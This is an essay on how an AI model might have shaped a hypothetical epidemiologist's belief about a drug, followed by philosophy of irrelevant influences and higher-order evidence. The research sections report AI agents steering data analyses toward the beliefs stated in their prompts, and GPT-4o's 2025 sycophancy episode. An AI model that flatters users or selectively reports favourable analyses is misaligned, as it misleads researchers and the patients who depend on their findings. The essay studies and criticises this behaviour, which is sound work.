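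A scientist therefore has good career reasons to use AI even if it harms science as a whole. But a 4.63% difference is small, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a program to classify images or find patterns in measurements. They have only preliminary results for conversational assistants.

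Their explanation for the narrowing is still useful. The amount of available data seemed to matter a lot in determining which topics attracted AI, whereas popularity and funding had almost nothing to do with it. The epidemiologist's assistant might likewise keep proposing studies she could do with the prescription records she already has. It would be harder to study why doctors prescribe the drug to some patients and not others, because those records don't contain the reasons.

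AI can also widen research. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out through slow experiments. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. AlphaFold made these neglected proteins easier to study by supplying the missing structures. They found no such shift in early drug development. Whether an AI tool widens or narrows research seems to depend on which questions it makes easier, and a general-purpose assistant could do either.

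### Which analysis she runs

The strongest evidence of selection concerns data analysis. Two researchers with the same data may exclude different patients or adjust for different characteristics, and each choice may be reasonable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, make these choices when they start with a belief.

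One of their four questions was whether coffee affects health, which they studied with a large American health survey. Each agent's instructions stated a belief for or against coffee in a short paragraph, then asked for a rigorous analysis of the data. Nobody asked for a particular result. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report. The team ran twenty agents with each belief on each question.

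On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the belief given in the agent's instructions. The gap between the two sides was almost zero in the first round, but it grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final analysis. For example, two agents studying whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state got essentially the same negative result. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding, while the agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Even when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the two sides reached opposing conclusions.

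Most of these analyses looked fine to reviewers. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, with three people rating each one, and a majority found no major error in 31. (The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, so passing this review is not a very firm endorsement.)

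In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, using four models, and discarded the one-third of analyses that failed an automated audit. Agents openly encouraged to hunt for favourable results supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

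The two studies' results may differ because the agents in the coffee study had to try a hundred analyses and pick one, which gave their beliefs many chances to influence the outcome. The epidemiologist's eighteen months were probably more like the coffee study, since she and the assistant could decide on each new analysis after seeing the last. But in both studies the researchers wrote the belief into the instructions, whereas her assistant would have had to infer it from what she asked.

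An assistant can also give her the first result she hoped for by chance, without favouring any conclusion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that the same request with the same settings could produce different analyses and conclusions from one run to the next. The models had only one attempt at the code, so an assistant that can correct its own errors may be more consistent. Still, if the first run happens to support the epidemiologist's hunch, she has little reason to repeat it.

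Some of these choices come before the statistics. She might ask the assistant to read thousands of doctors' notes and mark which patients had the disease. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of labelling in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several wordings of the request, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

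A researcher who picked a reasonable model and wording would have reached a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models, and for about half with small ones. The errors hid real effects more often than they produced false ones, so they could just as well have hidden a benefit of the drug from the epidemiologist. But where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases, so someone determined to find an effect could nearly always do so. The epidemiologist could get such a result without being dishonest, by trying a new wording whenever the labels looked wrong to her and stopping when they looked right.

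### Hasn't somebody always selected for scientists?

One could object that scientists have never seen a random sample of the evidence, because supervisors recommend papers, search engines rank them and fashionable topics attract funding. Messeri and Crockett accept that new tools have always been able to narrow a field. For example, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers began asking people about themselves more and observing their behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

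Human analysts also reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. In an earlier project cited by Bertran and colleagues, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In the immigration study that Miao and colleagues used as their benchmark, the gap between the AI agents was only 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

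The objection is largely right, and an epidemiologist who had spent eighteen months taking advice from one opinionated supervisor might have a similar problem. But she would probably know the supervisor's opinions and could allow for them. She can also see whether a database sorts papers by date or by citations, and change the order, but she has no comparable way to find out why her assistant chose these eight studies.

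Most scientists also get their papers, ideas and statistical advice from several places, and one source may supply what another leaves out. The epidemiologist got all of these from a single assistant, which may have leaned the same way each time. (Adding a second assistant would help less if the two models share the same errors.)

AI agents can also try many analyses quickly and cheaply. Each agent in Miao and colleagues' study took about fifteen minutes and cost $1.68, while a human team would need a lot of time to try a hundred analyses. The gap in statistical significance between the two sides was nearly nine times as large among the agents as among the human researchers. Statistical significance measures how hard a result is to put down to chance, so a reader who judged the immigration reports by it would find the agents' opposing conclusions more convincing than the humans'.

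### The alternatives nobody considered

Suppose the epidemiologist gives all her files to a careful colleague, who confirms that the eight studies exist, the quotations are accurate and the code produces the numbers in the paper. These checks won't uncover the other twelve studies, because they aren't in the files. They also won't show whether the analysis in the paper was the only one she ran or the most favourable of a hundred.

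Records can help with the second problem. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents run many reasonable analyses of the same data and log them all, then using the logs to estimate the "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied this to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5%. If the epidemiologist's result were that unusual, she would have good reason to distrust it, even if she could find no mistake.

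But the m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. Researchers' lists of the choices an analyst can make tend to be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a case in which about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from AI analyses did not fit a fixed list. It also gives an example in which a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

For instance, all the epidemiologist's analyses might compare people who take the drug with people who take nothing. The drug's users may have been healthier to begin with, a problem she could largely address by comparing them with people who take a different drug for the same condition. If neither she nor the assistant suggested that comparison, she could rerun her analysis with many different age limits and statistical models and still get the same reassuring answer.

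## When does learning of an influence give her reason to doubt a belief?

The epidemiologist has good reason to think that an assistant can influence a scientist's beliefs. But every belief has causes, and many have nothing to do with whether it is true. She may study this drug only because her old supervisor had a grant for it. If causes like that were enough to discredit a belief, she would have to give up nearly everything she knows. So she needs a way to tell which influences should worry her and which she can ignore.

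### The case for staying calm

Scientists have always relied on things they can't check for themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence. He argued that it can be rational to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even without knowing what those reasons are. The epidemiologist already trusts the doctors who recorded the diagnoses, the laboratories that ran the blood tests and the programmers who wrote her statistics software. She could view her reliance on the assistant in the same way.

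Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a similar attitude towards computer simulations. Many simulations are opaque because they involve more steps than any person could check. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists are still justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. To judge reliability, scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with measurements, see whether quite different models agree, and look at how well the same methods have worked before. They can also ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expertise fairly weak evidence on its own.

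If the assistant is reliable in this sense, its influence may even have improved the epidemiologist's judgement. Suppose it is better than she is at spotting badly designed trials. Eighteen months of reading its comments may then have made her better at it too, as a good supervisor might have. She might not have noticed this change either.

But this defence works only if somebody has shown that the assistant is reliable at the tasks she gave it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and warns that accuracy alone is not enough. His example is a program that two computer scientists trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their ID photos. It scored about 95% on a standard measure of accuracy, but its output could not justify believing that someone was a criminal, because accepted science gives no reason to infer criminality from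 facial features.

Durán also points out that a system may be reliable in one setting and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which produced diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. An assistant could be reliable when a user asks a neutral question and unreliable when she hints at the answer she expects. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a related difficulty for computational reliabilism, because one can assess reliability at many levels and a comparison between doctors and an AI may come out differently at each. So even if the assistant did better than most epidemiologists on medical questions, it might still do worse than this epidemiologist on the drug she studies.

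An assistant can also change over the months that someone uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch. If the epidemiologist's provider did the same, the assistant's good track record in her first few months is weak evidence about the version she used last week.

An AI is also harder to hold accountable than a colleague. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts public debate, stress-testing and other collective scrutiny among the marks of a reliable system, because they let people contest, audit and correct it over time. The epidemiologist can ask a supervisor why he recommended a paper, and other people in the department will remember when his advice was bad, but her AI provider can't tell her which conversations went wrong.

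Computational reliabilism is therefore a reasonable account of what would justify not worrying about the influence, but the epidemiologist doesn't have the evidence it requires. Philosophers disagree about whether that lack of evidence should itself make her doubt her belief.

### Oxford, Harvard and a puppy

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing,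 because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses his case to work out when such a discovery should change someone's mind. She defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have influenced Elise's views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are correct, but it does bear on the belief that she was born there.

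Steering and the old supervisor's grant both fit this definition. Vavova deliberately leaves open whether an irrelevant influence does any harm, so that calling an influence irrelevant doesn't settle whether to worry about it.

To find out what makes some of them harmful, she imagines an experiment. A participant watches a short video and then reads data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. The participant finds the data overwhelmingly convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. When she gets home, she finds an email in which the experimenters explain that half the participants saw a video with hidden images that primed them to interpret the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half found the data compelling. The experimenters can't disclose which half she was in.

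The participant can't cite her belief in pet therapy as proof that she was in the lucky half, just as the pilot couldn't cite her fuel calculation as proof that the thin air hadn't affected her. The experimenter might have been primed too, but she can dismiss that worry because she has no particular reason to think it happened. The participant does have a reason, since she has learned that there is a 50% chance she was primed.

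Vavova makes the same point with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that we might all be brains in vats. In the other, the friend confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put you in a vat. Only the second conversation should make you more worried.

Vavova's conclusion is the Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that someone has a good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim, she must adjust her confidence in it accordingly, as far as she can. For Vavova, being mistaken includes being overconfident or having reasoned badly, so the epidemiologist could be mistaken about the drug even if it works.

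### What makes a reason independent

A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in doubt or on the reasoning that led to it. So when the epidemiologist asks whether the assistant misled her, she has to set aside her belief that the drug works, the papers that convinced her and her own analyses. She can use the provider's message, the experiments on sycophancy and what she knows about how the assistant handled unrelated questions.

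A reason can be independent even if it comes from the same place as the influence. Vavova imagines that Cohen took a psychology class at Oxford about how students are swayed by charismatic teachers. He would not have taken the class at Harvard, but what he learned in it doesn't depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction, so he can use it to judge his own case. Similarly, the epidemiologist may have read about sycophancy in a paper that the assistant found for her. That paper can still give her an independent reason, because her grounds for believing it have nothing to do with the drug.

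Vavova admits that philosophers still have to work out exactly how to set a belief aside. Doing so could be difficult for the epidemiologist, because a belief she has held for eighteen months may have influenced her other beliefs. If she considers one research group careful partly because its trials supported the drug, she will have to set aside her opinion of that group as well.

On this principle, Cohen should probably lose some confidence. Leaving aside his view of the distinction, he thought Harvard was as good a place as Oxford to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter, the students at one of them tended to get it wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova adds that he could have relaxed if Quine, at Harvard, had been extremely charismatic and Ayer, at Oxford, a total bore, because the Harvard students would then have been more likely to believe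 something just because their teacher did.

The epidemiologist can compare herself in the same way with the rival who used the same assistant but suspected the drug was useless. She can't assume the assistant misled only the rival unless she is better trained or has some other advantage that doesn't depend on her view of the drug.

### Must she first prove that she can trust herself?

A stricter principle would require her to lower her confidence unless she has a good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken. Vavova calls this the No Independent Reason Principle. Under it, the epidemiologist should have doubted her belief long before the provider wrote to her, simply because nobody had shown her that the assistant was reliable.

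Vavova rejects this strict principle because it would require everyone to doubt almost everything. Nobody has an independent reason to think she isn't a brain in a vat, since the vat might have produced anything she could cite. The principle also treats a merely possible error the same way as a probable one, so it can't distinguish the experimenter from the participant with the puppy.

Roger White, another philosopher, also thinks that a demand for independent support leads to scepticism. He concludes that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning without such support. Vavova doesn't think this exception is necessary. If a person needs an independent reason only to *doubt* herself, she can keep most of her beliefs without arguing in a circle.

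Her principle has an awkward consequence. A scientist who never asks how her assistant works will come across fewer reasons to doubt herself, so she may be entitled to keep her confidence while a more curious colleague loses some. That may be correct about what each of them should believe given what she knows, but it is a poor guide to doing research. The epidemiologist would want a new blood test validated before she used it, even if nobody had shown it to be faulty.

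She can apply the strict principle to a blood test without becoming a sceptic, because she can check the result against other tests that she has no reason to doubt. It would be sensible to treat the assistant the same way. The strict principle becomes a problem only when it covers everything at once and leaves her nothing to check against. If her doubt did spread that far, Vavova's own principle would give her no guidance.

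### Could she dismiss the worry?

Several philosophers think that people like Cohen have less to worry about than Vavova claims. Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone in Cohen's position could consider himself lucky that his upbringing inclined him towards the truth. If he has good reasons for his belief, they are still good reasons after he learns what led him to them. On this view, the epidemiologist should look only at the trials and ignore the provider's message.

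Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the clearest evidence that they are wrong. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, just as she should if she read in an atlas that the capital is Augusta. Dworkin accepted these consequences, but a scientist can hardly do so. If a laboratory reported that a machine had been producing random numbers since March, the epidemiologist wouldn't keep a result from April just because it looked right to her.

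Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* gives another reason not to rely on luck. In one example, fairly sophisticated arguments have convinced a billionaire that income tax is theft. The arguments may be good, but the belief suits him so well that his interests probably helped to produce it, and Worsnip argues that this should lower the billionaire's confidence in it. In another example, a religious philosopher defends the view that irrelevant influences don't matter, a view that happens to protect her faith.

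The epidemiologist's belief is convenient too. She has spent a year and a half working on the drug and has drafted papers about it, so she would much rather have been right. She therefore had some reason for caution before the provider sent its message, and would have had it even if she had never used an assistant.

White accepts that Cohen should worry, but thinks the reason is his disagreement with intelligent people at Harvard. In White's view, where Cohen studied gives him no further reason to worry. To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students but that, if it had any, they would reject the distinction. He thinks Cohen should still worry, because smart people with the same arguments would have disagreed with him.

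Whether White is right matters for scientists who use AI, because a popular assistant with a bias from its training may give everyone in a field the same false belief, leaving nobody to disagree. Vavova argues that people in this situation can still have reason to doubt the belief. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, their agreement does not reassure someone who finds out. White could answer that unbrainwashed people *would* disagree, but for any belief there is some possible person who would disagree. This disagreement matters because of the evidence that the dictator made people unreliable, and that evidence would be worrying on its own.

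### What if more than one answer is reasonable?

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) offers a more promising defence. She argues for permissivism, the view that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. For example, palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems unlikely that everyone on one side is irrational. The two sides may just have different standards for weighing evidence.

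Suppose a woman grew up in a religious community and believes in God. She learns that if she had grown up elsewhere, she would have considered the same arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield thinks she can keep her belief, as long as both responses to the arguments are rational. Her community may have determined which rational belief she ended up with without making her irrational.

Schoenfield thinks an influence should worry us only when it may have made a belief irrational. One might object that the woman should still worry about whether her belief is true. Schoenfield answers with the case of a perfectly rational man who, alone in a cave and influenced by nobody, reasons his way to belief in God. If atheism is an equally rational response to his evidence, then, setting his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds to expect that his belief is true. A rule that required the woman to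 give up her belief would require him to give up his as well, and then two opposing beliefs could never both be rational.

Parts of the epidemiologist's work may be permissive in this sense. Two researchers could reasonably differ over how much weight to give observational studies compared with trials. If the assistant only nudged her from one reasonable view to the other, then by Schoenfield's argument, learning of the nudge might not give her reason to doubt her new view.

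The epidemiologist can't use permissivism to defend beliefs shaped by most of the steering found in the experiments. Permissivism concerns people who respond differently to the same evidence, but an assistant that shows supportive studies first gives different evidence to users with different hunches. Once she suspects that the assistant chose her eight studies this way, she can't keep treating them as a random sample and call that a reasonable difference of opinion.

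Schoenfield also thinks it matters when a belief was formed. People build much of their thinking around the beliefs and standards they acquire early in life, so these beliefs and standards are likely to fit together. A view picked up in graduate school may conflict with standards the student already had, so Schoenfield thinks Cohen may have more reason to worry than the religious woman. The epidemiologist is like Cohen, because she was already a trained scientist when she started using the assistant. If it taught her to accept weaker comparisons than she would have accepted two years ago, her belief may be irrational by her own standards.

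### When she should investigate first

Some philosophers argue that there are grey cases, in which someone who learns of an influence on a belief has a reason to look into the influence but not enough reason to give up the belief.

Suppose the provider announced that a fault had affected one conversation in a thousand. It would be odd for the epidemiologist to abandon her conclusion because of that, or to ignore the announcement. She could sensibly ask the provider for details. If the fault had affected the conversation in which she chose her comparison group, she would have good reason to give up the result, but if it had affected only users in another country, she could disregard it. If she can't get such details, she can look for new evidence about the drug or show the evidence she has to someone who hasn't been under the same influence.

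On this account, the reason to investigate is only a recommendation, so a person who has lost interest in the subject can leave it alone without being irrational. For the epidemiologist, it is closer to an obligation, because she has professional duties and her papers may lead other people to take the drug.

This idea is compatible with Vavova's principle if we think in terms of credences. The epidemiologist could lower her credence from 0.90 to 0.89 after the announcement and still believe that the drug works. The grey cases also give her something to do. She can't find out whether the fault affected her by revising her confidence, even by the right amount, but she might find out by making a phone call.

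### A real warning

Something similar to the experimenters' email happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company had begun the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's general instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what had happened, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable".

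OpenAI's fuller explanation, published on 2 May, shows how easily such a fault can get through. One of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

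Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The company had run several of the kinds of test that are supposed to show reliability, but they missed the model's sycophancy because none of them was designed to measure it specifically. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that computational reliabilism will justify trusting an assistant.

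A researcher who used ChatGPT that weekend had an independent reason to doubt some of what she concluded, because OpenAI's posts had nothing to do with her topic. The posts gave her the dates and the direction of the problem. But she had less information than the participant with the puppy, because no group of users was known to be unaffected and there was no estimate of how many conclusions the update had changed.

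She also couldn't assume that the model wasn't sycophantic before 24 April. OpenAI said the update made it *noticeably more* sycophantic, which only compares it with the previous version. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so the lack of earlier warnings is poor evidence that earlier versions didn't have the problem.

### Three versions of the provider's message

How much reason the epidemiologist has to doubt her belief depends on what her provider can tell her. If it had sent only the usual reminder that AI can make mistakes, the message would show only that steering was possible, and under Vavova's principle that would give her no new reason to revise anything. But she may already know from published measurements that sycophancy is common. Those measurements don't show how often it happens in conversations about drug trials, so hers is a grey case, which she ought to investigate.

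Now suppose the provider found that half of its accounts had received a version that favoured users' suspicions, but couldn't tell which half. The epidemiologist would be in almost exactly the same situation as the participant with the puppy, and would have to lower her confidence. She should worry more if the share were 70% and less if it were 30%. But a 50% chance that the assistant steered her isn't a 50% chance that the drug doesn't work, because the drug may work even if the assistant would have told her so either way. How far her confidence should fall also depends on how strong the steering was and what other evidence she has.

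Finally, the provider may know which way the assistant was biased. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. If the epidemiologist knew only that the assistant had been unreliable, she might not know whether it had exaggerated or understated the drug's benefit. If she knows that it favoured what its users suspected, she should become less confident that the drug works, and the rival who suspected the drug was useless should become less confident of that.

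The message she received indicates which way her confidence should move, but not what probability she should now assign. That is enough to make 90% hard to defend and to oblige her to investigate.

Knowing the direction of the influence also helps her decide which of her other beliefs to doubt. Suppose she concluded that the drug makes some patients dizzy, which she hadn't suspected and didn't want to find. A bias towards her suspicions wouldn't have led the assistant to invent that result, and might have led it to play the result down. The message therefore gives her much less reason to doubt the dizziness than the benefit, even though she learned about both from the same assistant.

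## How much confidence should she give up?

The provider's message gives the epidemiologist a reason to be less than 90% confident that the drug works, but that could mean 89% or 50%. Philosophers have studied how large the drop should be mainly through the example of the pilot in thin air. Some think the pilot should trust her answer no more than a coin toss, while others think she should keep all of her confidence.

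### The pilot's two numbers

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, adds probabilities to the case. Aisha, the pilot, wants to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps support, to degree 0.99, either that she has enough fuel or that she doesn't, but she has to work out which. She concludes that she has enough. Then she realises that pilots at her altitude risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and get such calculations right only half the time. In fact, Aisha is unaffected and her answer is correct.

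There is a case for both 0.99 and 0.5. The state of Aisha's brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, so her evidence about the fuel seems as strong as before. But it would be reckless to rely on that calculation to set off across the Pacific.

Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, traces the puzzle to a clash between two plausible principles. Evidentialism is the view that a belief is rational if and only if the person's total evidence supports it. Bridging is the principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while believing that the process that produced it is unreliable. Ye's example is a detective who thinks that the fingerprints show Jack to be the murderer. If he learns that someone planted them, they no longer point to Jack. If he learns instead that someone drugged him, so that he judges murder cases at random, the fingerprints still point to Jack, but he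 can hardly go on trusting his verdict.

The epidemiologist may have both problems. If the assistant showed her only supportive studies, those studies are weaker evidence than she thought, and would be for anyone. This problem resembles the planted fingerprints, and even philosophers who would let Aisha stay at 0.99 can agree that the epidemiologist has to allow for it. The philosophers' dispute matters for the other problem, the possibility that the assistant changed how she weighs evidence.

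### Matching confidence to reliability

Calibrationists think Aisha's credence should fall to 0.5. In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) builds this view from two principles. The first is that a person's credence in her conclusion should equal her expected reliability, meaning how likely she should think she is to have judged correctly. If pilots at Aisha's altitude were right 60% of the time, this principle would set her credence at 0.6.

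This isn't enough by itself, because a pilot could still use his fuel calculation to argue that he is reliable. Schoenfield imagines a cocky pilot who admits he would have expected to be right only half the time, but insists his calculation shows that he is right this time. Calibrationists rule out this reply by also requiring a person to estimate her reliability without using the reasoning in doubt. Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle includes the same restriction.

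Calibrationism explains why Aisha shouldn't fly on and specifies exactly how confident she should be. Adam Elga and David Christensen have defended versions of it. Roger White described a simple version, now often called guess calibration, although Schoenfield notes that White did not endorse it. Under this rule, if I conclude *q* from some evidence, my credence in *q* should equal how reliable I would have expected to be on that question beforehand.

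Guess calibration ignores what the evidence actually supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt illustrates this problem with Anton and Ana, who look at the same evidence. Anton reads it correctly and concludes *q*, while Ana misreads it and concludes that *q* is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. Under guess calibration, Anton should be 60% confident of *q* and Ana 60% confident that *q* is false, which makes her belief exactly as rational as his. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve, because someone could completely misread the evidence and still count as rational by matching her confidence to her expected reliability.

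Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, propose evidential calibration instead. Under this rule, a person's credence in the answer the evidence *actually* favours should equal her expected reliability. Anton should still be 60% confident of *q*, and so should Ana, even though she concluded the opposite. This restores the difference between good and bad reasoning, but Ana can't follow the rule because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. The epidemiologist has the same problem. If she and the rival who thinks the drug useless had read the same trials, the rule would require one of them to change sides, and neither could tell which.

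Christensen has a different answer to the objection that guess calibration makes rationality too easy to achieve. He says that someone who makes a mistake and then sensibly lowers her confidence is still less rational overall than someone who did every step properly. That seems right, and it means guess calibration can be good advice about what to do next without excusing the earlier mistake.

### Keeping the belief

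Steadfast philosophers think Aisha should stay at 0.99. Thomas Kelly tentatively held this view in his early work on disagreement, though on his later view she might lower her confidence somewhat, but not all the way to 0.5. Michael Titelbaum argues that a rational person can't be mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation. Declan Smithies holds that an ideally rational person would always know what her evidence supports, so evidence to the contrary could never mislead her.

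Their best argument is that, before take-off, Aisha should expect to be far more accurate if she follows the steadfast policy than the calibrationist one. One standard way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. A pilot who always gives 0.99 to the answer her instruments support will average about 0.01, while a pilot who goes to 0.5 will always score 0.25.

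Schoenfield replies that the plan that would be best if carried out perfectly may not be the best plan to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence illustrates this with someone who needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late, and who does better by planning to leave at 10. A pilot who plans to be steadfast at high altitude will end up 99% confident of the wrong answer about half the time. Her average score will be 0.49, much worse than 0.25.

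Sophie Horowitz points out an odd consequence of this distinction. If we judge plans by their results, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might be a good rule of rationality. Philosophers also disagree about whether calibrationists have to abandon the usual rules for updating on evidence. Topey argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* that they don't, once those rules properly cover beliefs about one's own place in time.

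The main problem with the steadfast view is dogmatism. If Aisha flew off with a plane full of passengers, few people would admire her, even if she was right about the fuel. The view also gives the epidemiologist little guidance. She is willing to believe whatever her evidence supports, but she has just learned that she may be bad at judging what it supports.

### Believing it and doubting the belief

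Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that calibrationism goes wrong in its basic structure. The encyclopedia sets out her argument for a version of the case in which Aisha's readings *entail* that she has enough fuel, meaning that the readings could not be correct if she didn't:

1. Aisha's evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. After she notices her altitude, her total evidence still entails this.
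3. Rationality requires her to believe what her evidence entails.
4. So rationality still requires her to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. If calibrationists are right, rationality also requires her to suspend judgement.

Together these mean that rationality requires Aisha to break one of its own requirements. Lasonen-Aarnio avoids this result by rejecting the fifth claim.

The first premise is part of the example. No set of trials entails that a drug works, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the same conflict can arise with weaker support, such as the support we have for believing something when we see it. The second premise holds when the readings entail the answer, because adding a fact to them can't change that. It is easier to deny when the support is weaker, since one new fact can turn good evidence into poor evidence, as the news about the fingerprints did. If the assistant selected the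 epidemiologist's studies, the premise is false for her. The third premise is hard to give up, because it explains why Aisha was right to believe her calculation before she noticed the altitude.

Calibrationists could remove the conflict by adding an exception to the third premise, so that people must believe what their evidence entails *unless* they have reason to doubt their reasoning. But someone could also have reason to doubt that she had applied the amended rule correctly, so it would need an exception too. Ranking the rules only moves the problem to the highest one. Calibrationists could resort to a single "Über-rule" that specifies the rational response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that such a rule would be too complex for anyone to grasp. Besides, if calibrationists accept one rule that no doubt can override, they need to explain why the simple rule about entailment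 can't have the same status. Darren Bradley has defended the Über-rule against Lasonen-Aarnio's criticism.

On Lasonen-Aarnio's own view, Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while thinking that her evidence may well not support that confidence. Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson have defended similar positions, which philosophers call level-splitting. The view is attractive because Aisha can take all of her evidence at face value, using the dials to judge the fuel and the altitude to judge her reasoning.

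Critics accuse level-splitters of allowing epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while judging that belief irrational. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen retells a case from Horowitz. Sam, a sleepy detective working late into the night, becomes confident that Lucy stole the jewels. His reliable partner tells him that he almost always misreads forensic evidence at that hour. Sam accepts this and concludes that the evidence probably doesn't point to Lucy, but he remains confident that she did it.

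Sam has to explain how he caught the right thief by misreading the evidence, and he can only say that he must have been lucky. Aisha's explanation would be stranger. She would have to say that if hypoxia led her to her answer, she was lucky to be hypoxic, because clear thinking would have led her to a false one. If she did this often enough, she could build up an excellent record of lucky successes and use it to declare herself reliable, which is a form of bootstrapping. The epidemiologist would have to publish a paper reporting that the drug lowers the risk but that her evidence probably doesn't show it.

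Epistemic akrasia isn't always so absurd. Chloe glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20, but she can't see exactly where it points, so she should be most confident that it is at 20 and give some credence to 19 and 21. But if it is at 19 or 21, what she sees supports a lower credence in 20 than the one she has. She should therefore think that her credence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, and still keep it.

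Chloe can keep her credence because she can work out in advance how the rational answer will differ from the true one. Sam has no such reason to expect a difference, since forensic evidence normally points to the culprit. If he doubts that it points to Lucy, he should doubt that she did it. Lasonen-Aarnio herself accepts that a pilot who ignores the altitude can be criticised. In later work she argues that Aisha's belief fits her evidence but shows a bad disposition, since people who ignore such warnings will usually go wrong.

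### When two rules conflict

Christensen thinks that both sides have found a real requirement and that Aisha can't satisfy both. In another of his cases, a pilot is working on a logic puzzle. A friend's note gives her two facts about which of their acquaintances were born in May, and she correctly deduces a third. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. Logic requires her to be at least as confident of the third fact as she is that both facts in the note are true, but her altitude gives her reason to doubt her deduction and not the note.

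Christensen thinks she should become less confident of the third fact, and that her beliefs will still be imperfect in some way once she does. He doesn't blame her for this, because he thinks people can fall short of what rationality requires without being at fault, as someone with delusional schizophrenia does. He also thinks such conflicts arise naturally from the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. Worsnip also finds two requirements in such cases, to respond to the evidence and to keep one's beliefs coherent, but he treats them as different in kind.

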